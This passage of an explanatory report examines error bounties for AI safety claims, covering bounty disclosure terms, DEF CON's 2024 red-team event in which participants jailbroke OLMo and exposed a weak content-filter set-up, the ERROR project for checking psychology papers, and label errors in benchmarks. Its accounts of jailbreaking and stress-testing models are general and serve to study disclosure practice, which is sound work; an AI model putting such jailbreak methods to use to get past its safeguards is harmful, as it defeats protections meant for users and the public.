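Bounty operators ask finders to keep quiet about software faults because criminals could use them before the company fixes them. Disclosing a wrong percentage in a safety claim carries no such danger, and keeping it quiet leaves readers relying on a figure that the finder and the developer know is wrong.

Current terms do not reflect this difference. Anthropic supports finders' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives written permission. Microsoft requires confidentiality while it works on a report, and asks finders to wait 30 days after the fix before publishing details that would help attackers. It can demand the bounty back from anyone who breaks these rules. If a company applied terms like Microsoft's to a system card and then denied that the card was wrong, there would be no fix, and the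 finder could have to wait indefinitely to publish.

OpenAI's security bounty drew criticism when it opened for restricting what finders could publish. They needed the company's permission, which it aimed to give within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told TechTarget journalist Culafi that the requirement was "shortsighted". She argued that the best researchers refuse to sign NDAs without a guarantee of pay, and that the public should hear about any risk OpenAI chose not to fix.

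NDAs can do more damage in private jailbreak bounties, because a successful jailbreak may contradict a public claim. Suppose a developer writes in a model card that outside testers found no universal jailbreak, and a month later someone in its private bounty finds one. The statement is still true of the earlier tests, but it will now mislead readers. The NDA may bar the finder from telling them, leaving the developer to decide whether to update the card. A narrower NDA could keep the method secret but let the finder say that a jailbreak exists.

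Rethink Priorities raised a similar concern in its report on safety bounties. Some people would explore a model's failures and publish what they found even without a bounty. If a company pays them on condition that they keep their reports private, the bounty reduces what the public learns.

### Why the companies keep the scope narrow

When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety problems because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. It added that investigating them takes a lot of specialist research. This is a reasonable objection to paying for every bad reply, since a developer can rarely fix one reply without retraining the model or changing a filter. The objection is weak for a wrong number, which is a discrete mistake with an obvious correction.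 It is stronger when a finder claims that a developer's test did too little to bring out what the model can do, because checking that could mean running the whole test again.

Companies also have to pay people to read the reports. Anthropic limited its jailbreak bounty to invited researchers so that it could answer them promptly. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SiliconANGLE that a limited scope often helps a company follow up on every report. The problem has grown since then. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) links Google's freeze of its open-source bounty to poor reports written with AI.

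Unclear standards are another difficulty. Two Google employees admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" until the company wrote separate rules for AI, TechRadar reports. People can disagree over whether a model's reply is harmful, and a company that pays for harmful replies has to settle each disagreement. An alleged error in a published number would be easier to judge, though one in a vague conclusion such as "on the cusp" would be no easier than a harmful reply.

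Some information is also too dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak for biological weapons would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop, which is a good reason to vet finders and keep their methods secret. Rethink Priorities expected this danger to grow as models improved. It advised organisers to review every year whether public testing was still safe, and to stop if the risk became too high.

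Several of the researchers behind FLARE-AI had already argued against narrow programmes in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They wanted developers to accept reports on many kinds of flaws, using bug bounties as a model, and to give good-faith researchers safe harbour. They also proposed a standard report format and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A standard format would speed up triage, because staff would know where to find the version, the evidence and the steps to reproduce the flaw. A company could also limit its spending by accepting many kinds of report but paying for only a few.

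That proposal addresses the companies' concerns about cost better than their concerns about danger, since a shared system spreads sensitive reports more widely unless someone controls who receives them. It also covers only flaws in AI systems, so developers could adopt all of it and still offer no way to report an error in a system card's table.

### An early assessment, and what followed

Rethink Priorities wrote its report in the first half of 2023, when OpenAI's ChatGPT contest was the closest example of a safety bounty. The organization concluded that such bounties were worth trying, at a cost of $50,000 to $500,000 each, but expected them to work less well than software bounties because developers can't fix AI faults as quickly.

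In its preferred design, an independent organisation or a government would set thresholds for dangerous behaviour, and members of the public would then try to show that a released model crossed one, for prizes of up to $1 million. It ranked two company-run designs lower. In one, a panel of experts would judge public entries, with prizes of up to $10,000. In the other, trusted finders would test private systems for up to $100,000.

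OpenAI and Anthropic have since put most of their jailbreak money into the last of these designs, with vetted finders and top rewards of $50,000 and $25,000. OpenAI's public safety bounty is closer to the panel design, especially in its case-by-case clause, although OpenAI's own staff judge the submissions. In every programme described here, the company that built the product also writes the rules and decides what to pay.

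The independent design is also the closest to an error bounty. Rethink Priorities suggested paying people who demonstrate dangerous capabilities that a company's chosen testers had not found. Such a demonstration would show that the testers had underestimated the model, which is one of the hardest mistakes to prove from a document alone. But the prize would go only to people who showed that a model was more dangerous than reported. Someone who noticed the wrong label on OpenAI's GPT-5 chart would have earned nothing, because that mistake made the model look worse than it was.

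## The 2024 trial that paid hackers to contradict a model card

The closest anyone has come to an error bounty on a safety document is Generative Red Team 2, a two-day event in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The organisers paid participants for showing that the OLMo model did not match its model card. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part and prepared 200 reports, and that the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool, an average of $37 a report. The conference's own account, *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* by DEF CON Franklin, gives a total of $7,850 shared among 48 people, which means about nine in ten participants earned nothing. McGregor and several colleagues judged the reports, so their paper is not an independent account.

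AI Village, which runs the conference's AI programme, had held a first event in 2023. More than 2,000 people tried to get bad replies out of leading models, according to *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance* (Goldman, 2024). A single bad reply was enough to score that year, but in 2024 AI Village wanted evidence of how a model behaved in general.

### A card written to be broken

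The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed OLMo. At the event, OLMo ran with WildGuard, a second Ai2 model that screens requests and replies for harmful content. Ai2 and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, had to write a new model card before the event because the old documentation contained test scores but no description of the model's purpose. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) pointed out in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that finders therefore had no stated purpose to report a flaw against.

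In the new card, Ai2 presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and set out what WildGuard should block. One typical claim was that the model "will refuse to answer at least 95 percent of toxic questions" about members of minority groups. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a participant, quotes it in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, the policy research centre at Georgetown University where he works. McGregor and colleagues call the card's claims "intentionally lofty and unachievable". The organisers also left out details on purpose, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, so that participants could earn money for finding omissions as well as false statements.

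A panel from Ai2 and UL Research Institutes played the part of a company deciding whether to revise its model card. The basic rule, according to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, was that a report earned a bounty if it led the panel to change the documentation. Participants who disagreed with the panel could appeal to the organisers.

The panel graded each report on three criteria, set out in AI Village's *Rubric*:

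- **Significance:** whether the report showed a violation of the card serious enough to justify changing the card or the model.
- **Evidence:** how the finder had chosen the prompts, how they had altered them, and whether they had enough.
- **Consistency:** whether a published test already covered the behaviour, and if so, whether the report agreed with it.

AI Village advised participants to look for behaviour that no published test covered. The judges would demand stronger proof from anyone who disputed a tested result. If someone reported that OLMo readily wrote malware, for example, the judges would examine the data more closely, because a test in the model card had found that it didn't. This is sensible for busy judges, since an earlier test is some evidence against the new report. But it made it easier to earn money by reporting untested behaviour than by disputing published results,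 and an error bounty would need to reward people for checking both.

The event's software recorded every prompt and reply, so a finder could not submit a few failures and hide many more successes. In spot checks, the judges found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data.

### Why one bad reply was not enough

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that the finder had produced an example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. AI Village's notes explain the problem with a model that behaves properly 99% of the time. Anyone trying prompts at random would need 100 attempts, on average, to get a bad reply. If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent attempts is

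1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model fails 1% of the time, a hacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one bad reply. A persistent hacker will therefore almost certainly find one, even if the developer's claim is true.

To refute a claimed rate, a finder has to count both attempts and failures. Suppose OLMo really does refuse 95% of toxic questions about minority groups, and a finder asks it 20 of them. There is a 64% chance that it answers at least one, but less than a 2% chance that it answers four or more. One answer is therefore no evidence against the claim, while four are fairly strong evidence, provided the 20 questions are a fair sample. Someone who tries 400 questions and submits only the 20 that OLMo answered has shown nothing about the rate, and the judges needed the logs to tell whether a sample had been selected this way.

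Even when the sample is fair, people can dispute what the claim covers. Shea-Blymyer asks whether the card should change if the model refuses only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people. A 95% average can be correct even if the model does worse on questions about some groups, and AI Village encouraged participants to look for such groups. Whoever runs an error bounty would have to decide beforehand whether a claim about an average also covers each group within it.

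Cattell and colleagues think some failures should be publicly reported even if they happen only once, such as Google's image software labelling a Black person as a gorilla.

After half a day of judging, the organisers changed the rules. They raised the bounty for a report that justified changing the card tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 payment for a single prompt that produced a violation. They then judged all earlier reports again and paid more than 20 bounties. Most of these were for jailbreaks, which participants could mass-produce, so the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if the finder showed a more general failure. McGregor and colleagues think the small payments gave people a sense of progress, and recommend that companies offer some recognition for single examples but limit it.

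### The security engineer and the policy researcher

One of the two participants McGregor and colleagues describe, a security engineer they don't name, began by submitting single jailbreak prompts and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The $50 tier helped him, but the panel then excluded jailbreaks from it, which frustrated him again. After several discussions with the judges, he put together more systematic demonstrations and won two $500 bounties, plus $1,000 for the best body of work. In all he earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total payout McGregor and colleagues report. According to DEF CON Franklin, the top earner, presumably the same man, had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

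The second participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card could be read as offering OLMo for legal advice. Shea-Blymyer's account closely matches this description. He also started with a jailbreak and earned his first bounty after adding statistics at the judges' suggestion. He then asked an organiser how a flaw differed from a vulnerability, and concluded that he should attack the model card rather than the model.

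Shea-Blymyer first tried to get OLMo to agree with common misreadings of the law. This worked, but he had to read every reply closely to decide whether it was wrong. He then asked about laws that didn't exist. When he requested a summary of an invented Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", OLMo gave him a bill number and a description. Any summary of an imaginary bill is false, so he no longer had to judge fine points of law. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each succeeded, but the judges asked for 20. He wrote 12 more, and the panel changed the card to warn users against relying on the model for professional advice. He also won the prize for best single submission.

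AI Village listed six strategies from easy to hard. Finding a hazardous use came first, but most participants attacked the content filter, which came fifth.

The legal-advice finding shows that an outsider can find a gap in a model card, document it and get it corrected within two days. It doesn't show that Ai2 learned much, because Ai2 had already ruled out legal advice in other documentation that the organisers hadn't given to participants. The correction only added a warning to the card. McGregor and colleagues write that the warning substantially reduces the risk of responsible users repeating two known incidents, in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up. That seems optimistic, since the warning helps only people who read the card.

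They suggest more cautious cards, in which the developer lists the uses it has shown to be safe and readers assume all others are unsupported. Ai2 then wouldn't have had to rule out legal advice by name. Finders would also have a definite list of claims to test, though a short list would leave them little to refute.

### A fault that participants could not see

The panel had expected the system to refuse every request that WildGuard flagged. While processing the reports, the panel discovered that the event's version instead sent flagged requests back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, and OLMo could still answer. This made jailbreaks easier, and many of the reports directly or indirectly reflected this weakness.

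Participants could see that harmful replies were getting through, but the organisers hadn't told them how the two models were connected. The fault also makes the reports harder to interpret, because a harmful reply might have meant that WildGuard performed worse than Ai2 had stated, or only that the event's system used it differently.

The same uncertainty could arise with a commercial product, because a developer can change a filter's settings after measuring the refusal rate reported in the model card. McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers document the performance of the whole system rather than the model alone. For an error bounty, developers would also need to record the settings behind each figure, so that the adjudicator could tell whether the figure was wrong when it was measured or the product changed afterward.

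### The disclosure process behind the event

The event tested Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a process that Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). Sven Cattell founded AI Village, and Avijit Ghosh is a policy researcher at Hugging Face. Ghosh told Goldman that someone who found a flaw in a small start-up's model could disclose it only by "posting on Twitter".

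Under the proposal, the developer first publishes a card with the system's intent and scope. The intent is what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible, such as a false-alarm rate of 0.001 for a program that detects malware. The scope lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. A finder then submits inputs and outputs and argues that they violate the card. The developer checks whether the examples support the report, then whether the behaviour is in scope and contrary to the intent. It can reject the report if the sample is biased, or ask for more data.

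A finder whose report is rejected can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can ask the developer for its own data to settle a statistical dispute, and the panel and developer can decide together whether the data is too sensitive to show the finder. Cattell and colleagues expect the appeal process to be controversial, but they argue that a developer shouldn't have sole authority over a report, especially when nobody else can verify the problem. If the report is accepted, the system stores the examples and reruns them periodically, because the problem may return in a later version of the model.

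The proposal also covers developers who state very little. If enough people use a general-purpose model for something its card doesn't mention, that use comes into scope and finders can report flaws related to it. Cattell and colleagues don't specify the threshold.

AI Village's *Prior Events & GRT2* explains why the right of appeal matters. Competition organisers can award prizes without justifying their decisions to the losers. In a bounty, a rejected finder can appeal or go public, so refusing a valid report has consequences for the organisers.

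The event mainly tested the early steps of the process, from the model card to the developer's review. McGregor and colleagues describe volunteers who took the participants' side and talked them through problems with their reports, but say little about formal appeals. Two days were too short to learn whether a flaw would return in a later model. AI Village released the underlying evidence in its *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset*, which contains all the requests sent to OLMo during the event.

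### What would carry over to a company's system card

A company could easily copy the logging, because requests to its models already pass through its own servers. It could also adopt the rule of paying a bounty whenever a report leads to a change in the card, but that would give it a reason not to change the card, especially if customers or regulators rely on it. Ai2 had much less to lose, since OLMo is one of the most open language models and the card was written for the event.

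The ambitious claims also made the finders' work easier. A company is unlikely to publish a claim it knows to be unachievable, so finders would probably need to search longer for each valid report on a real system card. The figure of $37 a report is therefore a poor guide to the cost of such a bounty. It also excludes the time of the judges, who worked nonstop through the weekend according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), and the time of the volunteers and software companies that supported them.

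The judges' presence in the room may have mattered most. McGregor and colleagues believe the event would have failed if they had not been able to talk to participants and sort out problems case by case. Both participants they describe improved their work after feedback. For an online version, McGregor and colleagues would want better instructions, public examples of successful reports, a tool for finders to label replies as safe or unsafe, and a reputation system to screen out people who submit misleading reports.

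The event is weaker evidence about errors in arithmetic, test code or methods. All the reports that McGregor and colleagues describe concern OLMo's behaviour, and most of the accepted ones came through a simple chat interface. Yet AI Village later wrote in *Generative Red Team 3* that the event had revealed a "deeper issue" with the tests behind the card, which it had assumed were accurate. It said some were faulty and could give false assurance about the model, but gave no examples. The organisers' rubric had made errors of this kind harder to claim.

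### Plans for a repeat

AI Village designed its next event around those tests. In May 2025 it announced Generative Red Team 3 for that August's DEF CON, with several models and a card for each, based on open-source tests. It would pay people for showing that the tests were incomplete or contained errors, which is closer to an error bounty than the 2024 rules were. In June 2026 AI Village's programme page listed no results, and in July the announcement still described the event as running online "in about a month".

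The organisers of a much larger contest in 2025 went back to counting successful attacks. Gray Swan (2025), a security company, reports that participants in its month-long challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. They succeeded 62,000 times and shared $171,800. The models were anonymous, so participants had no model cards to check the results against.

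One small vendor, HOL, does invite corrections to claims about its own product, HOL Guard. Its *Public research rules* allow evidence that makes the product look better, worse or the same. That would cover a mistake like the wrong label on OpenAI's GPT-5 chart, but HOL doesn't promise any particular payment.

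## Recruiting people to check published papers

A few authors go further than HOL and promise fixed payments for mistakes in their own work. The best known is the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who has for decades sent $2.56 to the first person to report each error in his books. This is too little to pay for anyone's time, and many readers keep his cheques as souvenirs instead of cashing them.

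In *Bug Bounty Program*, the psychologist Ruben Arslan offered larger sums for errors in his research papers. He set aside €2,500, half of his fellowship money for open science, and published a list of rewards.

| What the finder shows | Reward |
|---|---|
| A typo or a missing citation | A beer |
| Code that won't run without adjustments | €10 |
| A coding error that changes a number in the supplement | €10 |
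| A reasonable change to the analysis that substantially alters an estimate | €20 |
| A coding error that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion | €50 |
| A better statistical method that leads to a different conclusion | €100 |
| A coding error that changes a conclusion | €200 |
| A coding error that changes the main conclusion | €400 |

Arslan set these rewards partly by how easily he and a finder could agree on the error. A missing citation can be a serious fault, but people can argue about it at length, so he offered only a beer. He offered more for errors in preprints because he could still correct those papers easily.

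Arslan had already tried asking for corrections without paying. An anonymous form on his website brought in one report, which led to a published erratum. He received more corrections when his work annoyed other researchers, but he didn't want to annoy them regularly. He also judged the bounty claims himself. He promised to pay within two months or explain why the finder was wrong, and his terms included no appeal.

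### Similar offers in AI safety

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, made a similar offer in April 2025. It had just published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years. According to its *About Us* page, the group would pay $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about an important forecast.

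The project paid $500 each to two critics who had examined its forecast of when an AI company would have a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the project's forecasting methods extrapolated the growth of METR's time horizons (the length of task a model can complete).

The first critic, Peter Johnson, objected to a version of this method in which growth kept accelerating. Each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, and the first took about 4.5 months. Even an infinite number of such doublings takes only

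4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the time horizon reaches infinity in under four years, however weak the models are at the start. Johnson's complaint was that even "a sloth with an abacus" would get there within a few years, according to the AI Futures Project's blog post *AI 2027*. The team admitted that it had implemented the accelerating curve in a quick and crude way, but defended the curve as a real possibility.

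The second critic, a physicist who writes under the name titotal, ran the model backwards and found it fitted the past badly. The team traced much of the problem to a bug in how the code calculated how much AI speeds up AI research. Fixing that bug alone would have delayed the median forecast, the date by which the model gives a 50% chance of a superhuman coder, by about nine months. After the team also addressed Johnson's points and made a few improvements of its own, one forecaster's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, according to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

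The team fixed the bug but still rejected most of titotal's criticisms. It also concluded that accelerating growth deserved more weight than it had first assigned. Paying people to find errors had improved the code but had not resolved the disagreement over the assumptions.

The project spent $1,000 on corrections that moved a central forecast by more than two years. But the money may not have prompted the work, since titotal had been content to ignore *AI 2027* and examined the model only because the scenario kept spreading. The same offer for finding errors in an obscure safety document might attract nobody.

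In *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs*, benwr and Ladish (2024), staff at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, offered at least $1,040 in total for evidence about 21 of the organisation's beliefs. One reader disputed the belief that people need resources that would bring them into life-or-death conflict with powerful AI agents. Nobody can show that such a belief is wrong the way titotal could show a bug, so the staff had to judge the entries by how strong they found the evidence.

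Neither organisation sells AI models, so admitting a mistake probably costs them less than it would cost a developer.

### How ERROR works

An author's offer to pay for errors covers only that author's work, and most authors make no such offer. In February 2024, Arslan launched ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) with the psychologist Malte Elson and Ian Hussey, who studies research methods. ERROR pays people to check other researchers' papers, and Elson leads it at the University of Bern in Switzerland.

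Elson's favourite example of the problem is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which influenced austerity policies in Europe. Three years later a student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce its results for a class assignment. He found that a key spreadsheet calculation left out five of the 20 countries it was meant to include. This and two other errors had made the evidence look stronger than it was, though Reinhart and Rogoff stood by their overall conclusion. "We cannot seriously rely on coincidental discovery of errors," Elson told *Nature* (*Cash for catching scientific errors*, 2024).

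The university gave the project 250,000 Swiss francs (about $289,000 in 2024) to run until January 2028, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR*. The organisers planned to review 100 papers in that time. They pick highly cited psychology papers from 2015 onwards and ask the authors for permission. Authors who agree supply their data and code, and promise to take appropriate action if ERROR recommends it. The organisers then look for a reviewer with the right skills and no conflict of interest.

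The reviewer looks for mistakes in the code, differences between the code and the text, statistics that don't support the conclusions, and inaccurate citations. Russell Poldrack, a Stanford psychologist who did the first review, found this very different from ordinary peer review. He said in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that he closely examined what the author had done to see whether it was correct, rather than picking apart the study's design or interpretation.

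The organisers pass questions between the reviewer and the authors, and decide how serious each error is. The reviewer earns a base fee of 250 to 1,000 francs regardless of what they find, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs. The bonus is largest for errors that lead to a retraction or a major correction. The authors get 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. Authors can't put forward their own papers or choose their reviewers, which makes it harder to plant a mistake for a friend to find.

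### Nine reviews in two years

ERROR posted its first review in May 2024. By August the organisers had selected 134 papers, and authors had agreed to take part for 17 of them, about one in eight. To reach 100 reviews in four years, the project needed to publish one roughly every two weeks.

ERROR had published four reviews by July 2025, according to a letter from Elson that the statistician Andrew Gelman posted on his blog (Gelman, 2025). By April 2026 it had completed nine and was working on eight more. At that rate, it will have reviewed about 17 papers when its funding ends.

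One of the first four reviews found what ERROR called a "Major Error that affects a core conclusion". In 2018 Eric Hehman and colleagues had reported that police used lethal force more disproportionately in regions with stronger racial bias. Will Lowe reviewed the paper and reproduced the analysis. In January 2025 ERROR announced the finding and recommended that the authors seek a correction.

Another scientist thought this sounded like a common statistical mistake, in which researchers try to control for population by dividing the outcome by it. Division removes the influence of population only if the outcome grows in exact proportion to it. Hehman publicised the verdict himself, and other researchers praised him for it. Most errors found in the other reviews were much smaller. Some of those in a 2019 paper by Fernbach and colleagues on genetically modified food, for example, were probably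 typos.

One major error in four papers is weak evidence of how common such errors are in psychology, because the sample is tiny and includes only authors who agreed to a check and still had their data. Even 100 reviews would mostly cover papers by researchers who were willing to be checked. This is a problem for ERROR because measuring how often errors occur is one of its two main goals, according to Elson, Hussey and colleagues in *ERЯOR*. The other is to work out whether paying for error detection is worth the cost.

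### What a good check can miss

Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa, wrote the first paper ERROR reviewed. It was about a laboratory test in which people have to respond to one signal and hold back when they see another. Wessel had surveyed earlier studies and concluded that about 40% of them had set up the test badly.

Poldrack concentrated on this survey and checked a tenth of the studies in it. He found a coding mistake in one figure, some studies that Wessel had overlooked and some values Wessel had copied incorrectly. None of these changed the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study in the survey. The trainees found more mistakes but also made new ones. Wessel reported the errors to the journal's editor, who decided that they didn't need a correction.

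Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and one of the trainees had made the same mistake without catching it. Using a simulation, he estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained in his dataset after ERROR's review.

A figure of 96% sounds alarming, but any large dataset can produce one. Suppose each entry has a 1% chance of containing an error that nobody has noticed, and that the errors are independent. The chance that a dataset of 320 entries contains at least one is

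1 − 0.99^320 ≈ 96%

(These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Wessel's paper.) Most of the remaining errors could be as harmless as the ones Poldrack found. But a reviewer who found nothing wrong in a long system card couldn't justify calling it error-free. A list of the tables and scripts the reviewer had checked would be more useful to readers.

### Authors who don't reply

Few authors answer ERROR's emails. Of those who do, some no longer have the data or can't find it, and others say the law forbids them to share it. Technical solutions exist for the legal problem, but Elson told Nature that he doesn't press the point.

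Elson gives two reasons for asking authors' permission. Reviewers need data and code that often only the authors have, and he thinks other researchers will tolerate the project more easily if it doesn't check people against their will. He accepts that many highly cited papers will therefore go unreviewed. Authors who suspect a serious mistake in their own paper also have a reason to ignore the request.

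Even the first volunteer, Wessel, already knew Elson from college. He insisted on submitting a paper he had written alone, so that a serious error couldn't hurt a former student who was still looking for a permanent job.

Consent may matter less in machine learning. Rege's *The case for a bug bounty in ML* points out that researchers often put their code and models online and use public tests. A finder can therefore check many claims without asking anyone. This would work for an open model like OLMo, but a bounty on most claims in a commercial system card would need the developer to cooperate, just as ERROR needs the authors' cooperation.

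In 2024, ERROR's organisers applied to the Swiss National Science Foundation for money to expand into AI research, but there is no sign that they got it. The university's project page lists only its own Digitalization Commission as a funder, and Elson and colleagues don't mention AI research in the abstract of a 2026 talk about the project.

### Reviewers who drop out

Reviewers have also been hard to recruit. Elson said in 2026 that candidates often decline immediately, agree but never do the work, or stop replying after a few emails.

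Reviewers are hard to recruit partly because the work is difficult. Hussey says a reviewer may need more technical knowledge than a paper's authors, because it takes experience to know which errors are likely. To train more people, he began teaching a master's course on error detection at Bern in 2023, and King's College London ran a similar course at a summer school the following year.

Many of the people with these skills are doctoral students or postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). They may later need a job, a grant or a recommendation from the person whose paper they have criticised. In a discussion on the technology site Slashdot, titled *Pay Researchers To Spot Errors in Published Papers*, one scientist recalled a supervisor who saw no point in making trouble over another laboratory's poor work. The supervisor later found the scientist a first postdoc position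 in that laboratory. Hussey says the project tries to balance the power of reviewers and authors when it matches them. But matching them this way rules out some of the people most likely to have the skills and the time.

AI safety has a similar problem. Many people who could check a developer's tests already work for one of its competitors, and many others hope to work for the developer. People in either group could hurt their careers by publicly embarrassing the developer, or at least have their motives questioned.

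Higher pay might help. Wessel suggested that a postdoc on $58,000 a year would look for errors in a paper for $1,000, and Poldrack agreed that a strong enough incentive could work. But ERROR's top base fee is already worth more than that, and people still turn the work down. Perhaps most candidates are offered a lower fee, or perhaps the work takes longer than they expect. Academics also need publications to advance their careers, which a fee doesn't provide. The organisers plan to publish the reviews in a new journal, which could give reviewers something to list on a CV.

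### Whether "bounty" is the wrong word

Some people who support error checking dislike the idea of a bounty. In Digital Science's *The TL;DR on… ERROR*, Leslie McIntosh, the company's head of research integrity, said that "people who make honest errors are not criminals" and thought the term "bounty hunters" made them sound as if they were. She also feared that people who want to discredit science would use the errors to attack it.

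Elson and his colleagues expect most published research to contain mistakes, and don't think a minor one cancels a paper's contribution. They pay authors as well as reviewers, and an author can earn the full amount even when the reviewer finds minor errors. Hussey called Wessel's openness about his remaining mistakes "exactly what we're hoping to foster". The organisers still describe ERROR as a bug bounty for science.

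The rules address McIntosh's objection better than the name does. But a researcher who gets an unexpected email about a "bounty" on their paper hasn't read the rules yet, and may decide not to read them. Nobody has tested whether a gentler name would persuade more than one author in eight.

Her colleague Mark Hahnel liked the idea of paying academics for this work but doubted that it could grow. He asked who would pay a thousand francs a paper to check the two million papers that appear each year. ERROR's organisers start with the papers that other researchers use most and don't propose to check them all. They argue that funders should pay because funders lose money when new projects build on mistakes.

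Evidence from medicine supports starting with influential work. A newer project, Audit Clinical Evidence, looks for errors, fabrication and misconduct in published clinical trials. Its first two audits found 139 breaches of research integrity, according to an introduction to Jané and Mvududu (2026), in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*. Twenty-six clinical guidelines, 94 systematic reviews and 514 articles had cited the flawed trials. These are the project's own figures, and a citation doesn't mean that a guideline depended on the trial. Still, a few checks can matter to many readers if the operator chooses influential documents. The same is true of system cards, since a few companies write the ones that regulators and customers read most.

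### Paying for the check itself

The Unjournal pays researchers to evaluate papers and publishes the evaluations whether or not they find errors. In July 2025 it was aiming for an average fee of $450, according to a comment under Gelman's post. The commenter suggested that evaluators who found errors could also report them to ERROR and collect a second payment.

An evaluator on a fixed fee has no financial reason to exaggerate a small mistake or argue over its severity tier. But unless the organisation checks the quality of the work, the evaluator also earns the same for a quick read as for a week spent rerunning the code. Under Arslan's bounty, someone who spends that week and finds no errors earns nothing. ERROR's base fee pays reviewers for some of that time, and its bonus gives them a reason to keep looking.

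The base fee also pays for information that a pure bounty can't provide. Thanks to Poldrack's review, readers of Wessel's paper know that someone checked a tenth of the studies in his survey and found only minor errors. If nobody claims Arslan's €400, readers won't know whether his conclusions are sound or nobody checked them.

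## Finding wrong answers in the tests behind the claims

Many safety claims rest on test scores, and those scores depend on the test's answer key. A label error is a test question or data item whose recorded answer is wrong. Label errors suit an error bounty well because each is a separate mistake with a definite correction, and anyone who can see the questions can look for them. The organisers of one prominent AI test ran such a bounty in 2025. Later audits of the same test by several groups give some evidence of how much the bounty missed.

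### What a wrong answer does to a score

Suppose a share *e* of a test's recorded answers is wrong, and a model truly solves a share *a* of the questions. If the errors fall evenly across easy and hard questions, and the model never happens to give a wrong answer that matches the recorded one, then

score = *a*(1 − *e*)

A model that solves 90% of the questions on a test scores about 74% (0.90 × 0.82) if 18% of the answers in the key are wrong. If the test measures a dangerous ability, the model looks safer than it is. A developer that had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80% would wrongly conclude that this one didn't need them.

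The model's score drops by *a* × *e*, so stronger models lose more. On the same test, a model that solves 20% of the questions loses less than four points, while the one that solves 90% loses 16. A test can therefore work well enough for years and then become misleading as models improve. Even a perfect model can't score above 1 − *e*, which is 82% here, and people may mistake that ceiling for a limit of the model.

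Label errors can also raise a score. If a model gives the recorded wrong answer on a share *m* of the faulty questions, its score rises by *m* × *e*. This can easily happen when the model learned from data containing the same mistakes. The increase matters most in tests where a high score is reassuring, such as tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

### Confident learning

The standard automatic search for label errors is confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues developed. It works on data sorted into fixed categories. Suppose a developer's staff have labelled 1,000 replies from a model as either "refusal" or "help". (The numbers in this example are invented.) The search has five steps:

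1. Divide the replies into five parts. Train a classifier on four parts, use it to predict the labels in the fifth, and repeat until every reply has a prediction from a classifier that didn't train on it.
2. Set a threshold for each category. For "help", this is the average probability of "help" that the classifier gives to replies with that label. Suppose the thresholds are 0.80 for "help" and 0.90 for "refusal".
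3. For each reply, find the category whose probability reaches its threshold, and take the more probable one if both do. If a reply labelled "refusal" has an 85% probability of being help, it is a likely error. If the probability is only 60%, neither category reaches its threshold and the reply doesn't count.
4. Estimate the number of errors. Suppose staff labelled 900 replies "refusal", and the classifier confidently agrees about 840 of them and confidently predicts "help" for 21. The estimate is 900 × 21/861, or about 22 errors.
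5. Have people check the suspicious replies, starting with the labels that the classifier rejects most strongly.

The separate thresholds correct for a classifier that is generally surer of one category than another. But the method assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on a reply's true category. Staff might instead mislabel one kind of reply as refusals, such as those that open with an apology and then give the harmful instructions. A classifier trained on these labels could learn to make the same mistake, and the search would miss those replies.

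A test called RVL-CDIP contains many wrong labels, which a model can learn to repeat. It consists of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all the documents and found that about 10.5% were mislabelled. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for documents labelled as résumés to 31.3% for those labelled as letters.

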